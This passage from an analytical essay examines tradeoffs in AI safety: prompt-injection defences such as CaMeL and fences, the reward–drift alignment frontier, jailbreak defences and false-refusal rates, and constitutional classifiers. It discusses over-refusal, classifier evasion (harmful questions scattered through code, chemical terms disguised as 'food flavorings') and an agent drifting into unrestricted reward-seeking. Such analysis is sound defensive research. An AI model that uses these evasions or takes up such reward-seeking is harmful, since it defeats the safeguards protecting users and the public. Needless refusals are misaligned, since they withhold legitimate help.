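System-level defences limit what an attack can achieve, because the model may be unable to recognise it. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, CaMeL uses two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a plan before either model reads untrusted material. The other reads the untrusted material but has no access to tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. If the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of a web page, text on the page may distort the summary but cannot add another recipient.

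The trilemma does not apply to CaMeL because CaMeL is not a wrapper that rewrites prompts, but the two-error bound does. Like the agent that never pays, a strict policy always blocks an action that only untrusted text could justify. This makes the user's task impossible only if the task needs that action. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever the landlord's email requires, the agent's actions depend on the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls such tasks context-dependent and finds that some designs cannot do them, while others need a person's help. Of the 41 defences it reviewed, 33 also add computation, and 18 of those rely heavily on another language model.

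*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of agent tasks, with comparable task performance. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using attacks that adapt to the defence, and found that most of the defences either lost considerable utility or were insecure. On GPT-4o mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked every attack in the fixed benchmark but let through 28.0% of the adaptive attacks. Some defences held up, especially system designs.

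*CapLite* (2026) compares defences on small language models. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it used 93,700 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. The paper's own design, also called CapLite, had no successful attacks, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and used 17,100 tokens per task. Another defence, DRIFT, stopped every attack on only four of the models, and on those it completed less than 10% of the tasks under attack. CapLite's developers ran the comparison, so independent tests may be less favourable to it. If the figures hold up, most of CaMeL's extra computation came from its particular design and was not needed for its security.

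Figures from different papers are hard to combine. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a result for IPIGuard, a defence that plans tool calls in advance, in which attack success was below 1% and the agent completed 67.7% of ordinary tasks, using 14,605 tokens per task. In *CapLite* the same defence used 60,500 tokens. According to the survey, its figures come from different workloads and do not support a ranking.

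Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to defend because they depend on untrusted content at nearly every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies a CaMeL-style design to them and reports a token overhead of 1.88×. Adding a check in which two models inspect the page raised the overhead to 6.57×, and one type of attack still evaded it. Checking for a narrow class of attack missed others, while checking for a broad class interfered with ordinary tasks. The two-error bound describes this tradeoff, but the experiment cannot show whether these detectors were close to the bound.

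### What a fence guarantees

Benchmarks show which attacks failed, but do not guarantee that every attack will fail. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves such guarantees for plan-then-execute agents, in which a trusted planner fixes the steps before the agent reads any untrusted content, and a trusted monitor allows or denies every tool call.

Dongol measures security against a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker cannot use it to distinguish any secrets that the reference would not also reveal. Suppose a user wants the agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction that makes the agent send the calendar is not a leak, because a genuine meeting request would have had the same effect. If the instruction instead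 makes the agent send a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference never does so.

A fence is a rule that takes away certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that an agent with a fence is relatively secure for every plan and for a very wide range of model behaviour, including a model that obeys every instruction it reads. The theorem requires that injected instructions can call only the fenced tools, and that nothing restores those tools later.

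The proof compares the real agent with the reference step by step. An injected instruction can only produce a call to a fenced tool, which the monitor denies without any visible effect. The real agent then continues with its plan, so the attacker sees the same messages in the same order from both agents. If the plan raises the fence only after the agent has read the email, then before the fence is up the model can act on the email and reveal information it holds.

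Unlike the impossibility results, this theorem gives a defender something to build, but it has its own premises.

- Each injected instruction makes one tool call, and the model obeys on a schedule that does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The definition also compares only runs that send equally many messages between reads, so it can miss a leak through the number of messages.
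- Every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through the monitor, and a denied request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The agent has a plan. Agents whose model chooses each step as it goes are outside the theorem, and many useful agents work this way.

Dongol also leaves out attacks that make an agent do damage without revealing anything. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions.

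The definition of relative security does not include utility cost. If a task requires the agent to send a reply after reading an email, and the fence removes the sending tool, the agent cannot finish the task. It still counts as secure, because the reference has the same monitor and cannot finish either. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure in this sense, and that designers must check separately whether the agent can do its job.

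A small model of CaMeL's data tracking has the same limitation. It is secure whatever the language model that reads untrusted text does, but only because the monitor also refuses the honest reply. If the plan uses that language model's answer to choose between two public messages, the choice can reveal a secret even though neither message contains private data. Dongol did not analyse CaMeL's stricter mode, which is meant to prevent this.

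Asking the user for approval recovers some of the lost utility. If the user approves only the use of the sending tool, an injected instruction can make the agent send a different message under that approval. If the user approves the exact text of a reply, the agent can send nothing else, and Dongol proves that it eventually sends every approved reply, provided that the model does not obey injected instructions forever. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret equals the approved text. In terms of the two-error bound, the user's approval is a verification channel that the attacker cannot write to. However, the user has to spend time reading every reply before the agent sends it.

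## Helpfulness and harmlessness in aligned language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then align it, which means adjusting it to give the answers people want. Two aims of alignment are helpfulness, which means doing what the user asks, and harmlessness, which means not assisting with things like weapons or fraud. Many people expect that making a model more harmless will make it somewhat less helpful. *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, takes this view, arguing that safety training restricts what a model does and that every such restriction costs something.

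The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness illustrates the argument that robustness tradeoffs are fundamental limits, but it is not evidence for that argument. A constraint only removes options, so it cannot raise the best score a designer could reach, but it leaves that score unchanged if the designer would not have chosen those options anyway. For example, forbidding a travel assistant to insult customers does not make it worse at booking trains. Trained models are also rarely the best ones possible, so the next version may be both safer and more useful. Proving that harmlessness necessarily reduces helpfulness would require deriving the frontier between them for a stated class of models. A recent theorem provides a frontier of this kind, but for two other scores.

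### The best reward for a given drift

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a base model that gives each possible answer y to a prompt a probability π₀(y). A reward r(y) scores how well the answer matches human preferences. The developer looks for a new set of probabilities π that maximises

average reward under π − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

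KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero if the new model is the same as the old one and grows as they drift apart. The penalty λ sets the price of drift. The best choice multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The theorem gives the exact gain in average reward:

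gain = λ · [KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The proof takes the logarithm of the formula for π*, which gives r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z. Averaging r(y) over the new model's answers gives λ KL(π*‖π₀) + λ ln Z, and averaging it over the old model's answers gives −λ KL(π₀‖π*) + λ ln Z. The gain is the first average minus the second, so the λ ln Z terms cancel.

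Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and λ is 1. If the base model gives the good answer half the time, the best aligned model gives it with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731. The gain of 0.231 equals the sum of the two divergences.

| Base probability of the good answer | Probability after alignment | Gain | KL(π*‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
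| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.111 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 0.961 | 0.061 | 0.026 | 0.035 |

A better base model has less to gain, but its whole frontier is higher. With a drift of 0.111, a model that starts with a 0.5 probability of giving the good answer reaches 0.731. A model that starts at 0.9 needs a drift of only 0.105 to give the good answer every time. Improving the base model therefore moves the frontier, much as redesigning the plant changes Bode's total.

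For a fixed base model and reward, no model whose drift KL(π‖π₀) is no larger than that of π* has a higher expected reward than π*. The argument is the same one Johanson and colleagues used for poker strategies. This limit holds however the developer arrived at the model's answer probabilities.

A model can fall below the frontier by changing its answer probabilities in ways that don't affect the reward. Suppose there are two bad answers instead of one, each with a base probability of 0.25. The best aligned model lowers both to 0.134. Another model might give the good answer just as often but never give one of the bad answers. It earns the same reward, but its drift is 0.297 instead of 0.111.

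Other researchers had described the gain as proportional to the square root of the drift, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their formula disproves this. The square-root rule and the formula nearly agree when the drift is small. In the first row of the table, the rule gives 0.236 and the exact gain is 0.231. At a drift of 0.5, the rule gives 0.5 and the exact gain is about 0.45.

### Current methods and the frontier

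The gain also equals a covariance over the base model's answers, so a developer can estimate the frontier by sampling from the base model before alignment training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than a thousand answers per prompt, though small values of λ take more. They compared three methods with the estimated frontier on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding safely to prompts that invite harmful answers.

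Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. It was on or near the frontier for every N tested, up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning algorithms that change the model's weights, were well below the frontier at every level of drift, even though the reported runs were the best from a search over many settings for both algorithms.

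A developer who measured only PPO would therefore see a steeper tradeoff between reward and drift than the fundamental limit requires. Part of the gap may arise because the theorem lets a model set its probabilities separately for each prompt, whereas a trained network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change for one can affect another. Best-of-N avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged, but it must generate N answers for each one it returns. The two models tested were also small, with about one billion and seven billion parameters, and larger ones may come closer to the frontier.

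### What drift does and does not measure

The frontier would support the blog's claim if drift from the base model were the same as lost usefulness. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe drift as a proxy for how much of the base model's general ability survives, but in the two-answer example the model drifts by 0.111 because it gives the good answer more often. If the good answer is the correct one, all of that drift is an improvement.

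The drift can also be small when the failure is serious. Suppose the base model does something disastrous once in a million decisions, and the new model does it once in a hundred. The drift is about 0.08 per decision, less than in the harmless example.

Developers often use the KL penalty as a safety measure, to keep a reinforcement-learning agent close to behaviour they trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the base model only imitates the trusted behaviour. Suppose a person would never wire money to a stranger, but the imitator gives that action a probability of 0.1%. The imitator is still very close to the person by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes does what the person never does.

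Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could describe the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each such program, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some simple event that has never happened, and from then on pursues reward by any means. The imitator cannot use past data to choose between the two, just as a learner cannot choose between labelling rules that agree on everything it has seen. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the shorter one's weight. Once the event occurs, an agent can switch to near-optimal reward-seeking with a total drift from the imitator of only about Δ bits.

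More training data hardly increases the drift needed for the switch. Unprecedented events become more complex to describe as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A small allowance per action can also add up to the drift required. If Δ were 1,000 bits, an agent allowed 0.01 bits of drift per action could accumulate enough unused allowance to make the switch after 100,000 actions.

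No computer can run the ideal imitator, and nobody knows how closely real networks resemble it. The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous and that the agent is able to find it. In an experiment that used the openly available language model Mixtral-8x7B as the base, the agent did exploit the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but lack the tools to test one.

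The frontier theorem also takes the reward as given. In practice, developers use a proxy, a model trained on human judgements, which makes mistakes. Suppose a worthless third answer has a base probability of 0.01 but gets a proxy reward of 3, while the good answer has a base probability of 0.49.

| Penalty λ | Average proxy reward | How often the model gives the good answer | How often it gives the overrated answer |
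|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 49% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 60% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 66% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 44% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 2.97 | 2% | 98% |

Proxy reward rises throughout the table, while real quality rises and then falls sharply. A plot of usefulness against reward would therefore show a loss that looks like an effect of alignment but comes from an error in the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this error enters through an exponential in 1/λ, so light penalties are risky. They also prove that averaging n reward models moves the result towards the ideal at a rate of 1/√n if the models' errors cancel on average. A bias shared by all the models would remain.

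### Measuring refusals directly

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Hong and colleagues tested seven defences against jailbreaks on seven older language models. They measured accuracy with 570 multiple-choice questions, attack success with six types of jailbreak, and false refusals with 500 prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". They conclude that the tradeoff between performance and safety is unavoidable.

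Their averages support an observed tradeoff. SR, a defence that adds safety text to the user's prompt, cut attack success by 16 percentage points on average but nearly tripled false refusals. Attack success in this table is the simple mean over the six jailbreaks. The results for individual models are less consistent.

| Model | Defence | Accuracy | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
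| GPT-4 | None | 77% | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | SR | 82% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | ICD | 82% | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 2 | None | 31% | 7% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | None | 66% | 2% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | CST | 62% | 3% | 95% |

ICD adds examples of refusing malicious requests to the prompt. On GPT-4 it stopped as many attacks as SR with far fewer false refusals, so SR was not on the frontier. CST trains the model further on synthetic safety data, and on Llama 3 it made all three scores worse. In Mai and colleagues' own data, Llama 3 is better than Llama 2 on average on all three scores, although they cite the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as an example of how newer versions of models often gain ability at the expense of safety.

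The scoring exaggerates the tradeoff. An answer that apologised and then complied counted as a successful attack if the request was harmful, and as a refusal if the request was harmless. Some of the failures also occurred with only one combination of model and defence. With ICD, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 31% to 3% and its false refusals rose to 91%. The researchers traced these refusals to the model rejecting the example that ICD supplies instead of the user's question.

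*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can produce false refusals. A harmful training example, such as a request for help with a fake testimonial video, also contains harmless phrases like "can you help me" and "create a video". Training the model to refuse the request teaches it to associate those phrases with refusal too.

In one test, another language model removed the harmful content from each training request and kept the rest. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After safety training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the cleaned requests and 96% of loose paraphrases that had lost many of the original details. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests, the model refused 71% of the cleaned requests and 45% of the loose paraphrases, so it refused more often when requests were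 more similar to the harmful examples.

They then paired the cleaned requests with helpful answers and used the pairs as the harmless part of the training data. The next table compares these 248 examples with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a standard collection.

| Llama 3 model | Refuses general questions | Refuses school maths problems | Refuses difficult borderline prompts | Complies with harmful prompts (SorryBench) |
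|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| Trained with Alpaca | 57% | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| Trained with cleaned requests | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but every refusal rate they report for this model is above that level. The method gives up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness, so neither trained model beats the other on both scores. But a model doesn't have to refuse maths problems in order to refuse harmful requests, since the two look nothing alike. It refuses maths problems because of what the training examples happened to teach.

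### A watermark that shifts refusals both ways

A change unrelated to safety can also shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets someone with the key recognise the text. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) studied two watermarking schemes in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*. KGW uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into green and red lists, and makes green words more likely. The Gumbel scheme uses the key and the preceding words to generate the random numbers that pick the next word.

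Neither the KGW nor the Gumbel watermark depends on what the words mean, but both changed how often models refused. For Phi-3-Mini, false refusals rose by 14.2% under KGW and 43.5% under Gumbel, while unsafe answers became rarer. For Qwen2-7B, false refusals fell by 7.0% and 9.1%, while unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. In these two models, watermarking shifted the balance between caution and compliance. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B kept their low rate of false refusals but became less safe.

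The large Gumbel effect is surprising because the scheme leaves the probability of every answer unchanged when averaged over all keys. A single key can still change these probabilities. The effect may arise because the text just before an answer is often the same formatting for every prompt. The same random numbers would then pick the first word of every answer, and a key that happened to favour "Sorry" would raise refusals across prompts.

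Verma and colleagues repaired the damage with a form of best-of-N, drawing several watermarked answers and returning the one that a reward model scored highest. They first had to add some randomness to the Gumbel scheme, which otherwise produces the same answer every time. Choosing among two to four answers largely restored truthfulness, safety and the balance of refusals, and with four answers truthfulness matched or exceeded that of the original models. The watermark stayed about as easy to detect. For the Llama model, a combined detection score stayed at 0.937 with KGW and fell from 0.959 to 0.955 with Gumbel.

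Resampling reduced both unsafe answers and false refusals in the watermarked models, so they had not reached a frontier, where reducing one would mean increasing the other. The method required generating and scoring two to four answers. Its benefit grows only in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so most of the improvement comes from the first few.

### Classifiers outside the model

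A developer can add a separate program that monitors the conversation and stops it if it turns dangerous, instead of retraining the model. Anthropic trains such classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused 0.38% more of the harmless queries and used 23.7% more compute, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

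The first version checked the user's prompt and the model's answer separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. Some scattered a harmful question through computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others got the model to write in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, so the answer looked harmless on its own.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. The two-stage cascade runs every exchange through a classifier that uses little compute and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The production system replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines its score with that of a full classifier.

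| System | Computing cost relative to the first version | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. All three successors had lower rates of both vulnerabilities and refusals than the first version. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the first version again, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

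The last step, from the cascade to the production system, may be a tradeoff, because refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% as vulnerabilities fell. However, testers found only five vulnerabilities in the cascade and one in the production system, too few to show that the production system is more robust. Pooling the successors gives a firmer comparison with the first version. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first version's rate. This was not a controlled experiment, because the systems guarded different Claude models and the test questions and testers' rewards changed.

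Both errors could fall because the newer classifiers use more evidence. On its own, an answer about food flavourings could be harmless or dangerous, but the prompt usually makes clear which. The probe adds a different kind of evidence, since its mistakes overlap less with a full classifier's than two full classifiers' mistakes overlap with each other. Under the two-error bound for prompt injection, each addition lowers the smallest possible sum of the two errors by making harmful and harmless exchanges easier to tell apart.

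No tester found a universal jailbreak, one that works on all eight questions, against the production system. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the paid testers found none against the cascade either, and experts outside the programme later found one with considerable effort and automated tools. Evasive attacks can also reduce the model's accuracy. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one Claude model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one evasive attack and 32% under another. A new attack might reduce accuracy less.

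The average refusal rate does not show which users are refused. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the full classifiers did. If scientists working on related topics sent one query in a thousand and received every refusal, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that half of their queries were refused.

### The same words from different people

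Better training and more evidence can reduce all the errors described so far, because the harmful and harmless cases differ in ways a program could detect. The case for an unavoidable tradeoff is strongest when they do not differ at all. Suppose a nurse and a would-be poisoner both type "What dose of this drug is fatal?" into an anonymous chat. The model receives the same words from both, so its chances of helping the poisoner and of failing the nurse add up to 1, as with a genuine approval and a perfect forgery. A human expert who received the question in an unsigned letter would face the same tradeoff.

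Training on a reward does not remove this problem, because a reward gives each answer to a given prompt a single score, which has to average over everyone who might have sent that prompt. The developer settles any conflict between the interests of the nurse and those of the poisoner's victims when choosing the reward, before the reward-drift frontier becomes relevant.

The loss from this conflict depends on who asks and what is at stake. Suppose one in 10,000 people who send a question is malicious, and the model can only answer fully or refuse. Refusing is better only if answering the malicious person does more than 9,999 times as much harm as answering a well-meaning person does good. That is very unlikely for a fact printed on a medicine's packaging. It is quite possible for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, and in that case the best policy is to refuse everyone,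 even though legitimate researchers will have to look elsewhere.

A model can also do more than answer in full or refuse. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Response | Value to the nurse | Help to the poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Warning signs, safe limits and emergency advice | 0.8 | 0.1 |

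The last response helps the nurse far more than answering half the time would, and helps the poisoner far less. The model still treats both people identically, but it exploits the difference in what they need. This does not work for every question, because a chemist and a bomb-maker may need exactly the same step of a synthesis, and then any answer useful to one is useful to the other.

When a legitimate user and a poisoner need the same information, only context from outside the user's messages can help the model tell them apart. A hospital, for example, can tell the model that everyone using its system is a member of staff. The blog post describes a medical documentation assistant that hedges at terms like "self-inflicted". The setting shows that the user is a clinician, so a developer can fix the hedging by telling the model where it is working. A claim typed into an anonymous chat ("I'm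 a nurse") is weak evidence, because a poisoner can type it too.

Later messages may also separate the two, if one person asks about treatment and the other about avoiding detection. By then the model has already answered the original question, and a careful poisoner can ask a different service about avoiding detection. Checking credentials before answering avoids that problem, but it takes time, excludes people without credentials and requires users to give up their anonymity. It also fails whenever someone with valid credentials intends harm.

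## What could stand for frequency, plant and disturbance in an open-ended agent

An open-ended agent has tasks, tools and users that nobody has listed in advance. An example is a language-model assistant that runs a small company's office, where it answers email, pays bills, orders supplies and can sign up for new software when it needs to. Bode's law assumes a range of frequencies, a fixed plant and disturbances of a known kind, so anyone who claims a similar law for the assistant has to say what replaces each one.

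### Seven limits side by side

The table takes one proven limit from each of the earlier cases and answers the five questions for it.

| Case | Which controllers? | Which environments? | What is conserved or bounded? | Can a controller attain it? | Which premise could an agent drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops: Bode's integral | Linear, time-invariant and stabilising, with no unstable poles of their own | One linear plant, with a loop that falls off faster than 1/s | The total of ln\|S\| over all frequencies, conserved | All of them have it | The fixed plant |
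| Learned controllers: Fang and Zhu's floor | Every causal stabilising controller | One linear plant with a random disturbance | The size of the plant input, from below | Yes, in the example with Gaussian noise | Learning of a disturbance only after it acts |
| Bandits: Lattimore's frontier | Every strategy | Gaussian rewards with averages at most 1 apart | The worst-case regrets of the arms, jointly | Within a constant factor | Seeing only the chosen arm's reward |
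| Games: the poker frontier | Every strategy | One game and one model of the opponent | Gain against the model for a given exploitability | Yes, in games small enough to solve | Doubt about whether the opponent follows the model |
| Image classifiers: the bound of Tsipras and colleagues | Every classifier | One constructed problem and attack size | Robust accuracy for a given clean accuracy | Almost exactly | Having only features of these two kinds |
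| Prompt injection: the two-error bound | Every policy | One genuine and one forged situation | The sum of two error rates, from below | Yes | Having no independent check |
| Alignment: the reward–drift frontier | Every choice of answer probabilities | One base model and one reward | Average reward for a given drift | Best-of-N sampling comes close | The base model |

Six of the seven limits apply to controllers whether or not they are learned, while Bode's applies only to linear controllers. Each limit covers a narrow set of environments, such as one plant, one game or one pair of situations. Normally, only Bode's limit is a conserved total, but the sum in the two-error bound is also conserved when a forgery is perfect, because it then equals 1 for every policy. The games row describes poker because Go has no such frontier under its usual scoring.

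Bode's law spreads failure over a list of frequencies, and Lattimore's frontier spreads it over a list of arms. Fang and Zhu's floor is a single number, and the remaining four limits trade one score against another. People who say an agent's failures always reappear somewhere else usually have a long list of possible failures in mind, so they need an equivalent of frequency.

### Frequency

Frequency has three properties that matter in Bode's law. First, the list of frequencies is fixed, since every disturbance is a sum of sine waves whichever controller the designer picks. Second, the weights are fixed, because the integral gives every rad/s the same weight. If an agent could change the weights, it could lower the total by making its weak spots count for less. Third, causality links the frequencies, so a controller cannot change its response at one frequency without affecting others. Without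 a mechanism like causality, a designer could improve one entry in the list without affecting the rest.

**Arms** come closest to doing all three. The list is given, Lattimore's inequality counts each arm once, and all the arms draw on the same limited number of pulls. Lattimore's result applies if the office assistant must choose between ten paper suppliers, each supplier's average performance stays fixed, and the assistant sees only the service of the one it uses. But the assistant may find an eleventh supplier, drop one without trying it, or read other customers' reviews of all ten. Reviews give it feedback on arms it did not pull, which removes much of the tradeoff.

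**Prompts** make a poorer index. A designer could in principle list every prompt up to some length, but the list has no natural weights, since users and attackers decide which prompts arrive and change what they send when the model changes. Prompts are also only weakly tied to each other. They share one set of network weights, so training a model to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse others, but a developer can add a separate classifier that acts on some prompts and ignores the rest. Two situations are strictly tied together only when they produce identical input, as when a nurse and a poisoner ask the same question about a fatal dose.

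**Task families** work better, because a user has to describe the task and the description can be too short to identify it. Suppose a user has one of eight tasks in mind, each needing a different answer, but can send only one of four messages. The user and the system may agree on any code beforehand. For each message, the probabilities of the system's possible answers add up to 1. The eight success rates therefore add up to at most 4, and the eight failure rates to at least 4. The choice of code determines which tasks fail, much as a control designer's choices determine the frequencies at which performance suffers.

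*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) studies a more general version. It models the exchange between user and system as a cheap-talk game, in which one player sends a message that does not itself affect payoffs and the other acts on it, and derives bounds on the loss across several tasks. It traces the limits of such systems to a channel between user and system that cannot express enough and to a mismatch between the system's objective and the user's.

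In the small example, a fifth message would lower the minimum total from 4 to 3, and eight messages would lower it to 0. Real prompts allow far more messages, since 26 letters and a space can form more than 10^143 different texts of 100 characters. The information in a prompt is usually limited by what the user thinks to write, and the assistant can often get more by asking a question.

**Time scales** are the most direct translation of frequency, and for some tasks Bode's argument applies almost unchanged. Suppose the assistant orders bread for the company canteen each evening, and always orders as many loaves as the canteen sold that day. The next day's error is then the change in sales from one day to the next. Compare this with ordering the long-run average every day:

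| Sales rise and fall once every | Error compared with ordering the average |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% |
| 7 days | 87% |
| 6 days | 100% |
| 3 days | 173% |
| 2 days | 200% |

Any linear rule based on past sales that shrinks the error for some of these waves must enlarge it for others. A rule that learns the weekly pattern can cancel it and enlarge the error for waves that hardly occur in the canteen's sales. The law still holds, but it doesn't measure the harm done, because it gives a wave that never occurs the same weight as one that occurs every week. If the bakery accepted orders in the morning, after the assistant had seen how busy breakfast was, the delay would shrink and the table would no longer apply.

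Much of what an open-ended agent does has no time scale in this sense. Ordering bread has one, because the agent must repeatedly keep a number close to a target. Paying a forged invoice is a single mistake, and Bode's argument does not connect it to how well the agent orders bread.

### Plant

The plant is whatever the agent cannot alter. For a robot with a given sensor, the boundary between agent and plant is clear, and the resulting limits on performance are the best working model for a similar theory of agents. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) asked how well any policy can do with a particular sensor, regardless of the size of its neural network, the training method or the available computing power, in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*.

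For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, their answer needs two numbers. One is q, the best average reward without looking at the sensor at all. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor reading and the true state, which measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the state. No policy has an average reward above the largest p that satisfies

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

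where I is measured with natural logarithms. The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one showing heads with probability p and the other with probability q. A better sensor raises I and with it the limit. A task that is easy to do blind has a high q, which also raises the limit.

The coin under the cup is a simple test of the formula. A blind guess at a fair coin is right half the time, so q is 0.5. A glimpse that is right 80% of the time carries 0.193 units of information, and the largest p allowed is exactly 0.8, which the guesser reaches by trusting the glimpse. If the coin instead shows heads nine times in ten, the same glimpse carries 0.073 units and the formula gives a limit of 0.99. But the best policy is still to say "heads" every time and be right 90% of the time, because the glimpse never carries enough information to change the decision. Majumdar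 and colleagues allow other measures of information in the same theorem, and one based on total variation lowers the limit to 0.96. The theorem therefore rules out performance above the limit, but there may be no policy that reaches the limit.

The same argument extends to tasks with several steps by working backwards from the last step. In one test, a robot has five steps to reach a goal without falling into lava. Moving left, right and right again leads to the goal from every starting position, so a robot whose sensor gives no information can still earn an average of 3.425 points out of a possible 5. The theorem's limit for such a robot is 3.5. A poor sensor does little harm in this task because a fixed plan works well.

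A harder test has a robot choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles. Its depth sensor measures distances along several rays, with noise, and sometimes misses an obstacle. With 5 rays, no policy avoids a collision more than 79% of the time, a limit that comes from random samples and holds with 95% confidence. A neural network using 50 rays succeeded about 86% of the time. Training larger networks to reach 86% with the 5-ray sensor is therefore wasted effort, but the 79% limit doesn't apply to the 50-ray sensor.

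These results assume that the designer knows how the sensor behaves, that rewards are bounded and that the robot has a finite set of actions. The calculation also treats the robot's surroundings as if no controller were acting on them, so it can greatly overestimate what a sensor contributes. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, do not require bounded costs or finite actions, and they correct for the effect of control.

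Their starting point is an inequality from statistical physics, which they use to compare the real loop with an imaginary one whose sensor readings have nothing to do with the state. In the imaginary loop, a controller can do no better than follow a fixed plan. For every positive number β, the cost of any causal controller satisfies

cost ≥ F(β) − I/β

where F(β) is a discounted version of the best fixed plan's cost and I is an upper limit on the information that the sensor provides over the whole run. Each unit of information can lower this bound by at most 1/β. The designer then picks the β that gives the strongest bound.

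The correction uses the fact that good control makes a sensor less informative. Suppose the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the state varies with a standard deviation of 10, one reading can supply up to 3.3 bits about it. If the controller holds the state to a standard deviation of 1, a reading supplies at most half a bit, because noise then makes up half of the variance in the readings. A low cost J therefore limits the information, and that limit implies a minimum cost Φ(J), so no controller can have a J below Φ(J). Since Φ falls as J rises, J = Φ(J) at exactly one cost, and every causal controller has at least that cost.

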